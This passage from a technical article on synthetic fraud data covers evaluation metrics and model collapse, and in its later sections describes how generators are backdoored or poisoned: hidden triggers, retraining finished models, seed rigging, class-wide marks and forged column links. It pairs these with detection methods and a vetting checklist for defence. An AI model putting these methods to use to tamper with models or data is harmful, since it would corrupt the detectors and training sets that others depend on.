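|---|---|---|---|
| Real rows | 58 | 10 | 68 |
| Real and synthetic rows | 74 | 3 | 77 |

The second detector catches nine more frauds in total, so it looks like an improvement. The problem would be even harder to see from accuracy, which would rise from 99.68% to 99.77% if the test included 9,900 legitimate payments and neither detector raised a false alarm.

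Scores for the rare class alone are more informative. *CTTVAE* (2026) reports them for six imbalanced tables. When CTGAN's rows replaced the real ones, the score barely changed on one table, from 0.468 to 0.459, but fell from 0.893 to 0.428 on a second and from 0.790 to 0.327 on a third. Rows from a tabular autoencoder preserved most of the performance on the second table (0.838) but did worse than CTGAN's on the third (0.189). A generator's good results on other tables are therefore weak evidence that it will work well on the bank's table.

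Even a score for fraud alone averages over the five kinds, so the bank needs a separate score for each. It may not have enough test cases for that. A test set of 100 frauds will typically contain about three charity frauds, and has a 5% chance of containing none. To get about 30, the bank would need 1,000 held-out frauds.

Agostini, Maurino and Spahiu (2025), in *PuckTrick*, criticise the common practice of judging a synthetic table by training a quick trial model. They argue that it overlooks how few of the missing values, outliers and wrong labels found in real records appear in synthetic tables. On financial data, models trained on synthetic rows with deliberately added errors did better than models trained on the clean version. The bank should therefore test on payments as they arrive, before any cleaning.

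### Counting classes and subgroups

Counting rows takes less work than training detectors and works better for rare kinds of fraud, because the bank can generate as many synthetic frauds as it likes. If the generator had the proportions right, 900 synthetic frauds would include about 27 charity donations, and the chance of getting none would be $0.97^{900}$, or about one in 800 billion.

The bank has to count combinations of values, though, because CTGAN conditions on one value at a time, such as "fraud" or "gift cards". The synthetic table can contain plenty of frauds and plenty of gift-card purchases but no gift-card frauds. To find such gaps, the bank can cross-tabulate fraud against merchant type, customer age, country or any other attribute that matters.

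Synthetic data can also lose individual values. *Generating High-quality Privacy-preserving Synthetic Data* (2026) found that the categories missing from synthetic versions of a credit table and a census table made up only 0.058% and 0.003% of the real data. Even categories this rare matter, because a thief can choose to operate in one of them. *Synthetic data for ratemaking* (2025), a comparison on insurance data, reports that columns with very many categories can still be difficult for CTGAN.

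Counting finds only the gaps someone thought to look for. If no column records a fraud pattern, investigators must sort the real frauds by hand and write a rule that sorts the synthetic ones before counting. Counting also can't distinguish 27 different charity frauds from 27 near-copies of one. Near-copies are a privacy problem too. In *Privacy Measurement in Tabular Synthetic Data*, Boudewijn, Panfilo and colleagues (2023) warn that a collapsed generator's output clusters around a few real people and leaks information about them.

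### Precision and recall for generated samples

Distances between rows can reveal gaps that nobody has labelled. *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (2019) turns each item into a list of numbers and draws a sphere around it that reaches its $k$-th nearest neighbour in the same dataset. Precision is the share of generated items that fall inside at least one real item's sphere. Recall is the share of real items that fall inside at least one generated item's sphere. With $N$ real items $x_i$, generated items $y_j$ and radius $r_k$,

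$$\text{recall} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\,\|x_i - y_j\| \le r_k(y_j) \text{ for some } j\,\big]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. These are different quantities from the precision and recall of a detector, which concern false alarms and missed frauds.

*Scalable Single-Cell Gene Expression Generation with Latent Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that mode collapse shows up as high precision with low recall. In the bank's case, precision on the fraud rows would be close to 1 and recall about 0.8. But if only the charity frauds were missing, recall would be about 0.97, which most people would call good.

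Recall is also easy to inflate. A generated item far from all the others gets a very large sphere, which may contain real items that the generator never imitates. *Toward a Generalization Metric for Deep Generative Models* (2020) gives the extreme example of a "generator" that only copies the two training items furthest apart. The sphere around each copy reaches the other, so together they contain the whole training set. Precision is therefore 1, and recall on new data is very likely to be 1 too.

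Coverage, a measure from *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (2020), avoids this by using the spheres around the real items. It is the share of real items whose sphere contains at least one generated item, so the two copies would cover only the few real items close to them. *Rarity Score* (2022) explains that this helps because real data tends to have fewer outliers than generated data.

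Coverage can be misleading for small groups. There are only three charity frauds, so with $k = 5$ the sphere around each one must reach another kind of fraud and may contain a synthetic fuel fraud. Charity fraud then counts as covered even though it is missing from the synthetic data. The bank should choose a $k$ smaller than the smallest group, compute coverage separately for each kind of fraud, and scale the columns carefully, since every distance depends on the scaling.

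### Eleven generators on network-attack data

*Machine Learning for Network Attacks Classification and Statistical Evaluation of Adversarial Learning* (Zarkadis and Douligeris, March 2026) shows how far such checks can disagree. Zarkadis and Douligeris trained eleven generators on a dataset of about 170,000 network records, with 88 features and 44 labels (43 kinds of attack and normal traffic). They gave each generator a quality score out of 100 and checked the format of its table. Four generators passed their thresholds on both, and they trained a random forest, a standard classifier, on the output of each of the four.

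| Source of training rows | Quality score | Classifier's recall on real test records |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GAN | 60.43 | Not tested |
| PATE-CTGAN | 65.00 | 3.60% |
| Best CTGAN | 98.91 | 95.38% |
| Diffusion model built from decision trees | 99.93 | 95.26% |
| DistilGPT2, a small language model | 99.94 | 95.26% |
| Real records | – | 95.63% |

PATE-CTGAN, a version of CTGAN that gives up accuracy to protect privacy, scored higher than the plain GAN and reached the quality threshold of 65. But a classifier trained on the rows it generated was hardly more accurate than random guessing among 44 labels, which would be right 2.3% of the time.

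The quality score is the average of two comparisons, which measure how closely the distribution of each column and the correlations between columns match those in the real data. Neither depends on whether a row has the right label. The score also barely changes when rare attacks are missing. Leaving out an attack that makes up 0.1% of the records can't lower any column's score by more than 0.1 points. Because Zarkadis and Douligeris computed the score on the training records only, a program that copied those records would score 100.

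Their per-class results compare how often each attack occurs in the real and synthetic tables, not how often it is detected. They conclude from these frequencies that almost all the models generated enough records of each attack. PATE-CTGAN's label frequencies were fairly close to the real ones, with a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.0045, even though its rows were useless. The best CTGAN had a divergence of 0.00097, about what a generator would have if it omitted one attack making up 0.28% of the records (several hundred rows) and got everything else right.

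The classifier results rule out a large mode collapse in the three best generators. Zarkadis and Douligeris take them as evidence that there was no collapse at all, but the results don't show that, because the dataset has very few records of some attacks, such as Heartbleed, and the comparison reports no detection rate for any single attack. Someone choosing a generator for intrusion detection would need the detection rate for each of the 44 labels. The plain GAN's low score isn't strong evidence against its design, since each model trained for only 20 passes through the data.

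### When generators train on generated data

Gaps in coverage can grow when a generator learns from an earlier generator's output. If the bank retrains its generator on the combined table, charity donations make up 0.3% of the fraud rows instead of 3%, and the new generator is even more likely to miss them.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, showed that rare items disappear even if every generator reproduces its training data's proportions perfectly. Suppose that each new generator trains only on 100 frauds drawn from the previous one. The first batch has a 5% chance of containing no charity fraud, and once a kind has disappeared it can't come back. The other shares also drift at random until only one kind remains. Each kind's chance of being the one that remains equals its original share, which is 50% for electronics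 and 3% for charity donations. Shumailov and colleagues called the general effect model collapse and found it in a small language model that they repeatedly fine-tuned on generated text. The degradation was only minor when they kept 10% of the original data.

In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) trained StyleGAN2, a GAN, on 70,000 photographs of faces, then trained each new model only on 70,000 images from the one before. Within five generations, realism and variety had both declined, and an initially faint cross-hatched pattern had become obvious. When they sampled only more typical faces, the images stayed realistic but lost variety faster. A bank that discards odd-looking synthetic frauds could lose variety in the same way. In another run, they kept all the real photographs and added the output of every earlier model. Realism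 and variety still declined, but more slowly.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replied that collapse results from throwing old data away. In a simple linear model, each generation adds the same amount of error if new data replaces old, so the error grows without limit. If the data accumulates, generation $i$ adds error in proportion to $1/i^2$, and the total stays bounded, since the sum $1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + \dots$ never exceeds 1.65. Their experiments with language models and with diffusion models for molecules showed the same pattern. They didn't test GANs, and their autoencoder for faces was a partial exception because its error still rose slowly and the generated faces lost details such as glasses. In a fraud detector's training data, the equivalent loss would be transactions such as charity donations.

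The dispute is partly about how to define model collapse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, count eight definitions and show that both sides cited the same StyleGAN2 result, in which the FID doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. Alemohammad and colleagues counted any deterioration as collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues counted only error that grows without limit. A bank would not be much reassured if its generator levelled off at twice the original FID. The definition in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) suits a bank better, because it counts a model as collapsed if it does significantly worse than one trained on the same amount of real data. Schaeffer, who also worked on the reply, and his colleagues consider the popular fears overstated but the threat to rare data real.

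The average over many runs is also misleading here because a team usually runs such a sequence only once, as *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) points out. In the example with 100 frauds per generation, the average share of charity fraud stays at 3% forever, even though it eventually disappears in 97% of runs.

Research has not settled how much real data is enough, so a bank has no percentage to rely on. Alemohammad and colleagues found that fresh real data in every generation could stop the decline, but they tested simple statistical models and a diffusion model, not a GAN. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports stable results when 90% of each round's data was fresh. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (2026) cites earlier work in which even a small reserve of real data stabilised training,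 whereas *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) concludes that small fixed shares are not enough and that the amount needed is greater than earlier work implied.

*SynthSentry* (2026) observes that the known remedies work only for people who control the training loop, know the generator or hold labels. The bank does all three, so it can mark every synthetic row, leave the marked rows out whenever it retrains the generator, and add the year's newly confirmed frauds. An outside firm that buys a synthetic table should ask the seller whether the generator was trained only on real records.

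## Vetting a generator obtained from someone else

A bank that wants synthetic examples of fraud can get a generator from a vendor instead of training its own. The vendor's generator might be trained on fraud at forty banks, including kinds that this bank has never recorded. Teams that work with images also use outside generators because training takes so long. Rawat, Levacher and Sinn (2021) point out in *The Devil is in the GAN* that StyleGAN takes more than 41 days to train on one data-centre graphics processor. GAN training also needs a large dataset and people who can keep it stable. Public collections called model zoos offer trained generators for free, some from unverified sources.

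A supplier can tamper with a generator in two ways, which call for nearly opposite checks. One is to hide an output that appears only for one secret latent vector. The other is to make the generator put a faint mark on every item of one class, so that anyone who trains a model on those items builds a backdoor into it.

### A hidden output behind a secret latent vector

Salem, Sautter and colleagues (2020) presented the first backdoor for GANs in *BAAAN*. They trained one generator against two discriminators. One compared the generator's output for ordinary latent vectors with the real data. The other compared its output for triggered vectors, in which a single number had an extreme value, with a second dataset the attacker chose. Image quality hardly changed. The FID was 0.8% worse than a clean GAN's on handwritten digits and slightly better on small photographs and celebrity faces.

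In one of these tests, the trigger made the face generator produce only women. In another, it limited the digit generator to 0 to 4. In effect, an attacker with the trigger can cause mode collapse at will. An insider who could set the latent vectors could use such a generator to make a training table without gift-card fraud, while its output would look complete to anyone else who tested it. But the method requires control of the whole training run, and Salem and colleagues tested no defences.

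Rawat and colleagues showed that an attacker can manage with much less. Their attacker has two aims: the generator must produce normal output on ordinary latent vectors, and a chosen output, the target, on the trigger. The training loss has one penalty for each aim. They describe three families of attack:

- **TrAIL** trains a generator from scratch with the extra penalty. The attacker needs the training data.
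- **ReD** retrains a finished generator to imitate its own earlier output on ordinary latent vectors (this kind of imitation is called distillation) while producing the target on the trigger.
- **ReX** leaves the finished generator's parameters alone and adds new units that produce the target.

ReD and ReX need neither the original data nor the original training code, so anyone who can download a generator can alter it and upload it again. Rawat and colleagues used ReX to make StyleGAN produce a stop sign instead of a face for one latent vector. The attack took less than a day on one processor and changed the pixels of the model's ordinary faces by just over 2% on average.

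The main measurements come from smaller GANs. The figures below are for CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. The target was a cartoon devil's face, which looks nothing like the photographs. The last two columns give the squared distance between the target and the closest image a defender could find, first by drawing a million random samples and then by guided search.

| Generator | FID | Closest of a million samples | Closest found by guided search |
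|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 51.4 | 1,078 | 263 |
| BAAAN | 54.3 | 337 | 0.22 |
| TrAIL | 53.6 | 857 | 0.51 |
| ReD | 51.5 | 1,069 | 0.002 |
| ReX | 51.6 | 1,078 | 363 |

The FID rose by only 0.1 with ReD and 0.2 with ReX. No buyer would notice that, especially as a buyer rarely has a clean copy to compare it with. These generators are weak, since an FID of 51 is poor by current standards. The StyleGAN case is better evidence that the attack works on a good generator.

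### Why random sampling misses the backdoor

The obvious check is to generate many items and look at them, and in theory this should eventually work. A network's output changes continuously with its input, so latent vectors very close to the trigger must also give strange outputs. Rawat and colleagues prove that if the trigger lies among the vectors a user might draw, and the target is clearly unlike the real data, the chance of drawing a strange output is greater than zero.

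It can still be far too small to matter. In their example, the latent vector has 128 numbers, each equally likely to be positive or negative, and strange outputs appear only when all 128 are positive. The probability is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{128} = 2^{-128} \approx 3 \times 10^{-39}$$

Someone who had drawn a billion samples every second since the Big Bang would have had about one chance in a trillion of seeing one.

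In experiments, the closest image to the devil's face among a million from the ReD and ReX generators was about as far from it as the clean generator's closest image. The BAAAN and TrAIL generators produced closer images, but even the closest did not resemble the face.

Sampling does catch a cruder attack, in which the attacker mixes target images into the training data. Rawat and colleagues found that the generator reproduced the targets reasonably well only when they made up at least 10% of the data. At that proportion, the targets appear regularly in the generator's ordinary output.

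Some suppliers keep the generator on their own servers and sell access to it. A dishonest supplier could run two generators, a clean one for ordinary requests and another for the trigger. All the ordinary output would then be clean, so sampling it would reveal nothing. A buyer who wants to vet a generator therefore needs the model file itself.

### Inspecting structure, activity and outputs

A buyer who has the model file can first examine the network's structure without running it. Rawat and colleagues recommend looking for parallel branches, blocks of zeros among the weights, unusually large constants, layers that only spoil gradients, and a network much bigger than published ones for similar tasks. The two-generator trick is easy to see because the file contains an extra branch and a switch. ReX leaves blocks of zeros where the new units have no connection to the old ones. ReD changes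 the parameter values but keeps the architecture, so it leaves no such trace.

A user can also run the network and record which units activate. Units that stay inactive for thousands of ordinary latent vectors may be there only to respond to a trigger. Outputs that jump when the input or the weights change slightly are another warning sign. Rawat and colleagues propose these checks but report no detection results for them.

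The guided search in the table uses optimisation to inspect a generator's outputs. It starts from a random latent vector, follows the gradient that reduces the distance between the output and a suspicious image, and repeats this from several starting points. On CIFAR-10 it recovered the devil's face almost perfectly from the BAAAN, TrAIL and ReD generators. Against ReX the search got no closer than it did with a clean generator, probably because the separated units leave almost no gradient to follow. A search aimed at the added units worked better, but the defender would have to know which units those were.

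These successes are seriously limited because the search was given the attacker's own target image, whereas a real buyer has to guess what to look for. Rawat and colleagues suggest searching for outputs far from typical ones when the target is unknown, but their measurements don't cover that case. Research on diffusion models faces the same difficulty. The survey *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models* (2024) criticises one detector for assuming that the defender already has a candidate trigger, since finding a trigger is often much harder than verifying one. *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models* (2025) reconstructs a candidate trigger, then adds it to many different random inputs. Nearly identical outputs indicate a backdoor, and varied outputs suggest a clean model. A trigger that produces a range of outputs, like the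 one for women's faces, would presumably be harder to catch this way.

Rawat and colleagues summarise which check catches which attack. An asterisk means that the check needs considerable expertise or inside information.

| Attack | Structure | Random sampling | Search by optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second generator behind a switch | Yes | No | No |
| Target images mixed into the training data | No | Yes | Yes |
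| BAAAN | No | No | Yes* |
| TrAIL | No | No | Yes* |
| ReD | No | No | Yes* |
| ReX | Yes* | No | No |

No single check detects every attack, so a buyer has to combine them. Examining only the generator's structure misses ReD, and examining only its outputs misses the hidden switch.

A ReX backdoor in a large generator might escape both inspection of the model and a search of its outputs. The altered StyleGAN had no suspicious blocks of zeros, because the new layer was fully connected. Rawat and colleagues conclude that searching its outputs seems to be the only way to find that backdoor, but they report no search results for StyleGAN. Output searches failed against ReX on the smaller GANs, though one did find the ReX target on a small variational autoencoder.

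### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A buyer can also try to destroy anything hidden in the generator. Rawat and colleagues tested two ways of doing this on generators of handwritten digits. One is pruning, which switches off the units that respond least to ordinary latent vectors. When they switched off half the units in one layer, ordinary digits stayed largely intact, but the hidden image became badly distorted in every generator except BAAAN's. When given the trigger, the pruned ReX generator produced an ordinary digit.

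The other method trains a fresh network to imitate the suspect one on ordinary latent vectors. These do not include the trigger, so the fresh network is not trained to produce the target. This removed the hidden image from all four generators. The squared distance between the target and the output on the trigger rose from less than 1 to between 980 and 2,314.

Both results are preliminary. Imitating a generator as large as StyleGAN takes a lot of computation, and a buyer with enough computation to do this might not have needed to download a generator. Imitation also copies everything the generator does in ordinary use, so it would preserve a mark that appears on every image of a class.

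### When the trigger matters for training data

A trigger too rare for random sampling to find is also unlikely to affect anyone who generates training data from random inputs. If a million random draws never reach the trigger, a training set of 900 rows drawn the same way almost certainly won't contain its output.

Random sampling can still help to limit how often strange outputs are likely to occur. If a strange output had a probability of three in a million, a million samples would contain none only about 5% of the time ($0.999997^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx e^{-3}$). So if the bank inspects a million rows and finds none, it can be fairly confident that the rate is lower than that, and that its 900 rows have less than a 0.3% chance of containing one. This depends on the inspection recognising strange rows, and a plausible but false payment is harder to recognise than a devil's face. Even if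 one such row were among the 10,900, it would rarely change the detector.

The latent vectors a buyer samples depend on the random seed. Computers usually generate "random" numbers by a fixed calculation from a starting value, the seed, so the same seed always gives the same sequence. A supplier who knows which seed the buyer will use can therefore work out, for example, the fifth latent vector the buyer will draw and make it the trigger. That vector looks ordinary, but the generator produces the target from it as the fifth item.

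The supplier can learn the seed without breaking in. Rawat and colleagues note that it could publish sample code that sets the seed, as StyleGAN's does. This is usually done for a good reason, to let other people reproduce the same images. But many buyers will run the sample code first and may never change it. The supplier can also plant more than one target. In an experiment on a generator of piano music, Rawat and colleagues used ten different triggers, all of which led to the same drum sound.

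A supplier who controls the seed can skew the synthetic data even without a backdoor. With an honest generator, the chance that the bank's 900 synthetic frauds include six or fewer charity donations, instead of the expected 27, is about one in a million. A supplier who tried a million seeds could therefore expect to find about one that produced such a table, and could recommend that seed in the documentation, while every part of the generator would still pass inspection.

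The bank can avoid this by choosing the seed after the generator arrives, without consulting the supplier, and recording it so that others can reproduce the table. It should also draw latent vectors from the standard distribution for that kind of generator. Rawat and colleagues regard an unusual distribution prescribed by the supplier as a warning sign, because gaps in it could hide a trigger from anyone who samples as instructed. These steps don't stop an insider who can enter latent vectors directly, so the bank should restrict that access.

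Rawat and colleagues argue that a backdoor does harm even if it is never triggered. A compliance officer who learned that a generator could produce illegal images would shut it down, and the company might have to show that no such images had reached its training data. This argument is persuasive for a service that shows images to the public, but less so for a bank that has kept its seed and its 900 rows, because the bank can check exactly what the generator produced.

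### Generators that mark every image of a class

*Data-Chain Backdoor* (Lu, Li and colleagues, December 2025) describes an attack that works however carefully the user chooses the seed. The attacker trains a diffusion model on images in which every picture of one class, such as airplanes, carries a faint pattern. The model learns the pattern as part of what airplanes look like, so a user who asks for airplanes gets good, correctly labeled images that contain the pattern. A classifier trained on those images learns to associate the pattern with airplanes. The attacker can then add the pattern to a picture of anything else to make the classifier label it an airplane.

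Lu and colleagues trained diffusion models from scratch on CIFAR-10 with five kinds of pattern, then trained classifiers on equal numbers of real and generated images. The table shows how often the pattern made the classifier give the attacker's answer.

| Pattern | Success when the attacker marked every image of the class | Success when the attacker marked half |
|---|---|---|
| SIG (regular stripes) | 99.6% | 76.3% |
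| U-COMBAT | 79.8% | 65.2% |
| COMBAT | 75.0% | 63.5% |
| LC | 72.2% | 14.1% |
| Narcissus | 63.3% | 58.6% |

The generator reproduced stripes best and tended to weaken fine detail. Marking every image of one class in ten put the pattern in only 5% of the classifier's training images, because half of those images were real.

The usual quality checks would miss all of this. The FID was between 9.0 and 9.5, compared with 9.0 for a clean model. Classifiers trained with the marked images correctly classified 94.2% to 94.4% of ordinary test images, compared with 94.5% for those trained with images from a clean generator and 93.8% for those trained on real images alone. A team that trained on synthetic data and tested on real data would correctly conclude that the generator had helped.

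Training a large diffusion model from scratch is expensive, so an attacker would rather fine-tune an existing one by briefly training it on new images. Lu and colleagues tried this with Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, on ten classes of larger photographs, with golf balls as the marked class. After simple fine-tuning on marked images, the backdoor worked only 2.5% of the time and the FID was 79, compared with 23 for fine-tuning without the backdoor, because the pattern also appeared in other classes. An unskilled attacker would therefore rarely succeed, and the poor image quality would make the attempt easy to notice.

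Adapting the pattern and adding terms to the loss raised the success rate to 46.5%, with an FID of 24.8. Stripes reached 63.7%. Fine-tuning took about one processor-hour, compared with 393 for training a model from scratch on a larger set of classes. The success rates may be slightly inflated because the test patterns were stronger than those in the fine-tuning images.

Lu and colleagues then applied two standard defences to the finished classifiers. Fine-Pruning removes units that are inactive on ordinary images, but no amount of pruning removed the backdoor while keeping accuracy high. For each class, Neural Cleanse finds the smallest pattern that makes the classifier assign other images to that class. It flags a classifier if one class needs an unusually small pattern, but it flagged none of these.

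Looking at the images doesn't help much either. In *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used an untampered diffusion model but altered its internal representation of some images partway through generation. They marked 20% of the target class's training images, and the backdoor worked 71.7% of the time on average across six image sets. Twenty people, told what such marks typically look like, tried to pick the marked image out of five. They were wrong 80.2% of the time, about the same as the 80% expected from guessing.

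Neural Cleanse missed this backdoor too. Another defence, DataElixir, uses a diffusion model to clean the training images. It lowered the attack's success rate on three of the image sets, but only to between 51% and 82%.

A buyer who checks only the file that holds the generator's parameters can miss tampering, because that file can be identical to the original while the script that runs the generator adds the marks.

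When Xiang and colleagues added the COMBAT pattern directly to generated images, it worked only 7.9% of the time on average, far less than the 63.5% to 75.0% that Lu and colleagues found. The low figure probably reflects the experimental conditions more than any natural resistance of generated images. Even on real images, the pattern worked only 22.7% of the time in Xiang and colleagues' experiments. They also used small training sets, with 100 original images per class in three of the six, and marked a smaller share of the class.

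### Has this been shown for GANs?

Researchers have used a generator to carry a backdoor into a downstream model, but only in a form that is easy to notice. In *Augmentation Backdoors*, Rance, Zhao and colleagues (2022) did this with DAGAN, a GAN that takes a real image and returns a new one of the same class. They altered it so that, when given a handwritten 1, it sometimes returned a 0 with a small pattern on it. The label remained "1", so the classifier learned to read a 0 with the pattern as a 1. This work came before that of Lu and colleagues, who believe they are the first to examine a generator as the carrier of a backdoor into downstream models.

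At the best setting, the pattern worked 99.65% of the time, but the classifier's accuracy on ordinary digits fell from 99.25% to 83.30%. Across all settings and both datasets, accuracy fell by between 16 and 58 percentage points. Any test on real data would reveal this drop, and a glance at the images would also reveal a problem, since some labeled 1 plainly show 0s.

Rance and colleagues suggest that their choice of GAN may have caused the losses, because DAGAN normally copies an image's features without needing to know its class. Another design might do better. When they tried to make the generator add the pattern to a quarter or three quarters of the 1s, it seemed to add it either never or always, which resembles mode collapse.

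There is little reason to doubt that a GAN can carry a hidden mark without losing quality, although neither Lu and colleagues nor Xiang and colleagues tested one. If every real airplane in the training data has stripes, a discriminator can recognise an airplane without stripes as generated, so the generator has to add stripes. An honest team could also produce a marked generator if someone had marked the source data before the team trained on it.

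None of these experiments used tables either. In a table, the mark would be an unusual value or combination of values. CTGAN would probably blur a mark in the last digits of an amount, because it generates an approximate position on a bell curve. A mark that uses a category, such as a rare merchant code, would survive more easily.

The bank should use the generator only to produce fraudulent payments, because it already has plenty of real legitimate ones. A mark in the synthetic frauds then can't directly train the detector to approve stolen cards, though it could still cause false alarms, for example about a particular merchant.

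### A vetting procedure

The cheapest checks come first, and several of them can end the process early.

1. **Consider training the generator yourself.** CTGAN is small enough for most teams to train on their own table. An outside generator makes sense mainly when it has learned from data that the team can't get, or costs too much to train.
2. **Insist on the file and the code.** If the supplier offers only access to its servers, treat the output as data from a stranger, since nobody can vet the generator.
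3. **Get the file from its original developer.** ReD and ReX alter finished generators, so a copy from a third party is riskier. If the developer publishes a checksum, a short code computed from the file, compare it. Open the file on an isolated machine, because some formats can run programs when loaded.
4. **Read the code that generates the items.** Look for a fixed seed, an unusual distribution of latent vectors, branches that depend on the latent vector, and any step that changes an item during or after generation. Replace the supplier's script with your own if you can.
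5. **Compare the structure with the published design, layer by layer.** The attack on StyleGAN added 4.7 million parameters to 26.2 million. Rawat and colleagues doubt that an increase of 18% would attract attention, but it would in an exact comparison. Reject the generator if the supplier can't explain an extra layer.
6. **Record the activity on about 10,000 ordinary latent vectors.** Switch off the units that hardly respond, and check that the output stays the same. If it does, use the pruned version.
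7. **Search the outputs for whatever would do the most harm.** For images this might be illegal content, and for the bank it might be copies of its own customers' records. Run the same search on a generator you trust, because a distance such as 263 means nothing without a comparison.
8. **Choose your own seed, then inspect the items you will actually use.** Compare them with real items separately for each class. In a table, check whether any value is much more common under one label than it is in the real rows. For images, train a small classifier to tell real from generated ones in each class. A class that it separates far more easily than the others deserves a closer look, although Lu and colleagues and Xiang and colleagues did not test this check.
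9. **Train the downstream model with and without the generated items.** A large drop in accuracy on real data is a reason to reject the generator, and would have exposed the doctored DAGAN. The absence of a drop proves little, as the marked airplanes show. Keep the model trained only on real data and run it alongside the other. If one approves a payment that the other would block, have a person look at it, because a mark that came from the generator should fool only the model that trained on its output.

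## Protecting the source data and the delivered dataset from tampering

Even a generator that nobody has tampered with reproduces the flaws in its training data, and anyone who handles the finished dataset can alter it. An outside firm that receives synthetic payment records because the real ones are confidential cannot compare the two. If its fraud detector performs badly, the cause could be tampering, the accidental loss of quality that is common in synthetic data, or fraud that is hard to predict.

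### Tampering before, during and after generation

Liu and colleagues measured how much damage an insider could do. They used CTGAN, a tabular autoencoder and a normalizing flow, which turns random numbers into rows through reversible steps. They fitted each generator to three public datasets of 21,000 to 50,000 rows and tampered with the process at different points. They then trained three kinds of classifier on the synthetic rows and tested them on real ones. The table gives the percentage change from an untampered process. The last column is the change in the Wasserstein distance between the real and synthetic data.

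| Tampering | Logistic regression | Random forest | Neural network | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before:** flip 10% of labels | −1.32 | −4.69 | −2.87 | +388 |
| Flip 30% of labels | −2.05 | −9.38 | −4.34 | +284 |
| Flip 50% of labels | −43.18 | −41.04 | −44.03 | +295 |
| Keep only the top 50% of features | −24.62 | −21.51 | −23.04 | +430 |
| Keep only the top 30% | −2.04 | −6.38 | −2.77 | +650 |
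| Keep only the top 10% | −2.03 | −11.75 | −8.89 | +2,927 |
| Replace the source with random numbers | −23.79 | −8.59 | −55.53 | +1,335 |
| **During:** train for 10 passes instead of 100 | −1.12 | −1.59 | −1.61 | +100 |
| Use a much simpler generator | −2.10 | −1.21 | −1.36 | +7 |
| **After:** add heavy noise | −41.33 | −0.82 | −2.17 | +1,079 |
| Double every number | −18.17 | −1.17 | −1.64 | +856 |

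Each figure is an average over several generators and tables, so none describes CTGAN alone. Flipping 10% of the labels reduced accuracy by only 1.3% to 4.7%, although Liu and colleagues conclude that even small manipulations can cause substantial losses.

The collapse at 50% has a simple explanation. The labels are binary, and the attack flips a random share $r$ of them. If a row's true probability of having label 1 is $p$, its probability after the attack is $p' = (1-r)p + r(1-p)$, so

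$$p' - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1 - 2r)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Flipping 10% of the labels moves each row's label probabilities closer to one half, leaving 80% of the original distance. Flipping 30% leaves 40%. In both cases the more likely label stays the same, so a classifier with enough data can still find it. Flipping 50% reduces the distance to zero for every row, so the labels are random and no classifier can learn anything from them.

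A receiver could detect such an extreme attack without any real data by training a classifier on half the synthetic table and testing it on the other half. If the classifier does no better than guessing, the labels are worthless.

Smaller amounts of tampering can do more harm at the bank than these averages suggest, because fraud is rare. Flipping 10% of its 10,000 labels at random would mark 990 legitimate payments as fraud and leave only 90 real frauds correctly labelled, so about 92% of the recorded frauds would be false. Every payment would then have at least a 10% chance of being labelled fraud, so a detector that learned these probabilities and blocked payments at 5% would block all of them.

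The results for removing features are harder to explain. All three classifiers lost much more accuracy when half the features remained than when only 10% did. Yet Liu and colleagues describe keeping 10% as the strongest form of this attack and say that it caused the largest drop in accuracy. It did increase the distance most. Since the attack keeps the features that a random forest ranks as most important, 10% may be enough for fairly good predictions, but that doesn't explain why keeping more would hurt. A single failed run couldn't explain it either, because losing all accuracy in one of the nine combinations of generator and table would lower the average by only about 11 points. Without results for each combination, the experiment shows that removing features can do harm, but not how the harm depends on the number removed.

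Distance is also a poor guide to damage. Heavy noise increased it by 1,079% but barely affected the random forest, while flipping half the labels increased it by only 295% and ruined every classifier. Accuracy can also mislead. A forest trained on random numbers lost only 8.59% in accuracy, presumably because the most common label is right most of the time. A receiver should therefore try several kinds of classifier and score the rare class separately.

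### Forged links between columns

An attacker can also tamper with the data without changing any column's totals. Suppose half of the bank's 100 frauds happen at night and half are online, with 25 in each combination. An insider changes the 25 night-time shop frauds into night-time online frauds, and the 25 daytime online frauds into daytime shop frauds. Half the frauds still happen at night and half online, but the table now contains no night-time shop fraud. A generator trained on it will probably produce few or no examples of this fraud, so a detector trained on the generator's output could miss stolen cards used in shops at night.

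Mohus, Li and Yang (2025), in *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning*, tested this attack on a GAN and a diffusion model, both trained normally on small photographs of faces. To link high cheekbones with being male, they replaced 58% of the photographs while keeping the number of faces with each feature the same. The correlation between the two features (on a scale from −1 to 1) rose from −0.135 to 0.440 in the GAN's output and from −0.063 to 0.161 in the diffusion model's, while the FID hardly changed.

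An attacker would rarely control 58% of a dataset. In a test with another pair of features, the effect became statistically significant once the attacker controlled more than 10% of the data.

Mohus and colleagues also report that the share of generated faces with each feature did not change significantly, so checking features one at a time would find nothing. But in one comparison of 20 generators, the share of faces with high cheekbones ranged from 6% to 51%, compared with 45% in the source photographs. With that much variation, the test could have missed even a sizeable shift.

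### Whether an honest GAN passes on a trigger

Experiments on triggers hidden in a GAN's source data have had conflicting results. Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2022), in *Turning a Curse into a Blessing*, added an almost invisible trigger to some of the traffic-sign images on which they trained a GAN. They used a separate classifier to look for the trigger in the GAN's output. The classifier found no triggers when 1% or 2% of the source images were poisoned, and found them in only 2% of the output when 50% were poisoned.

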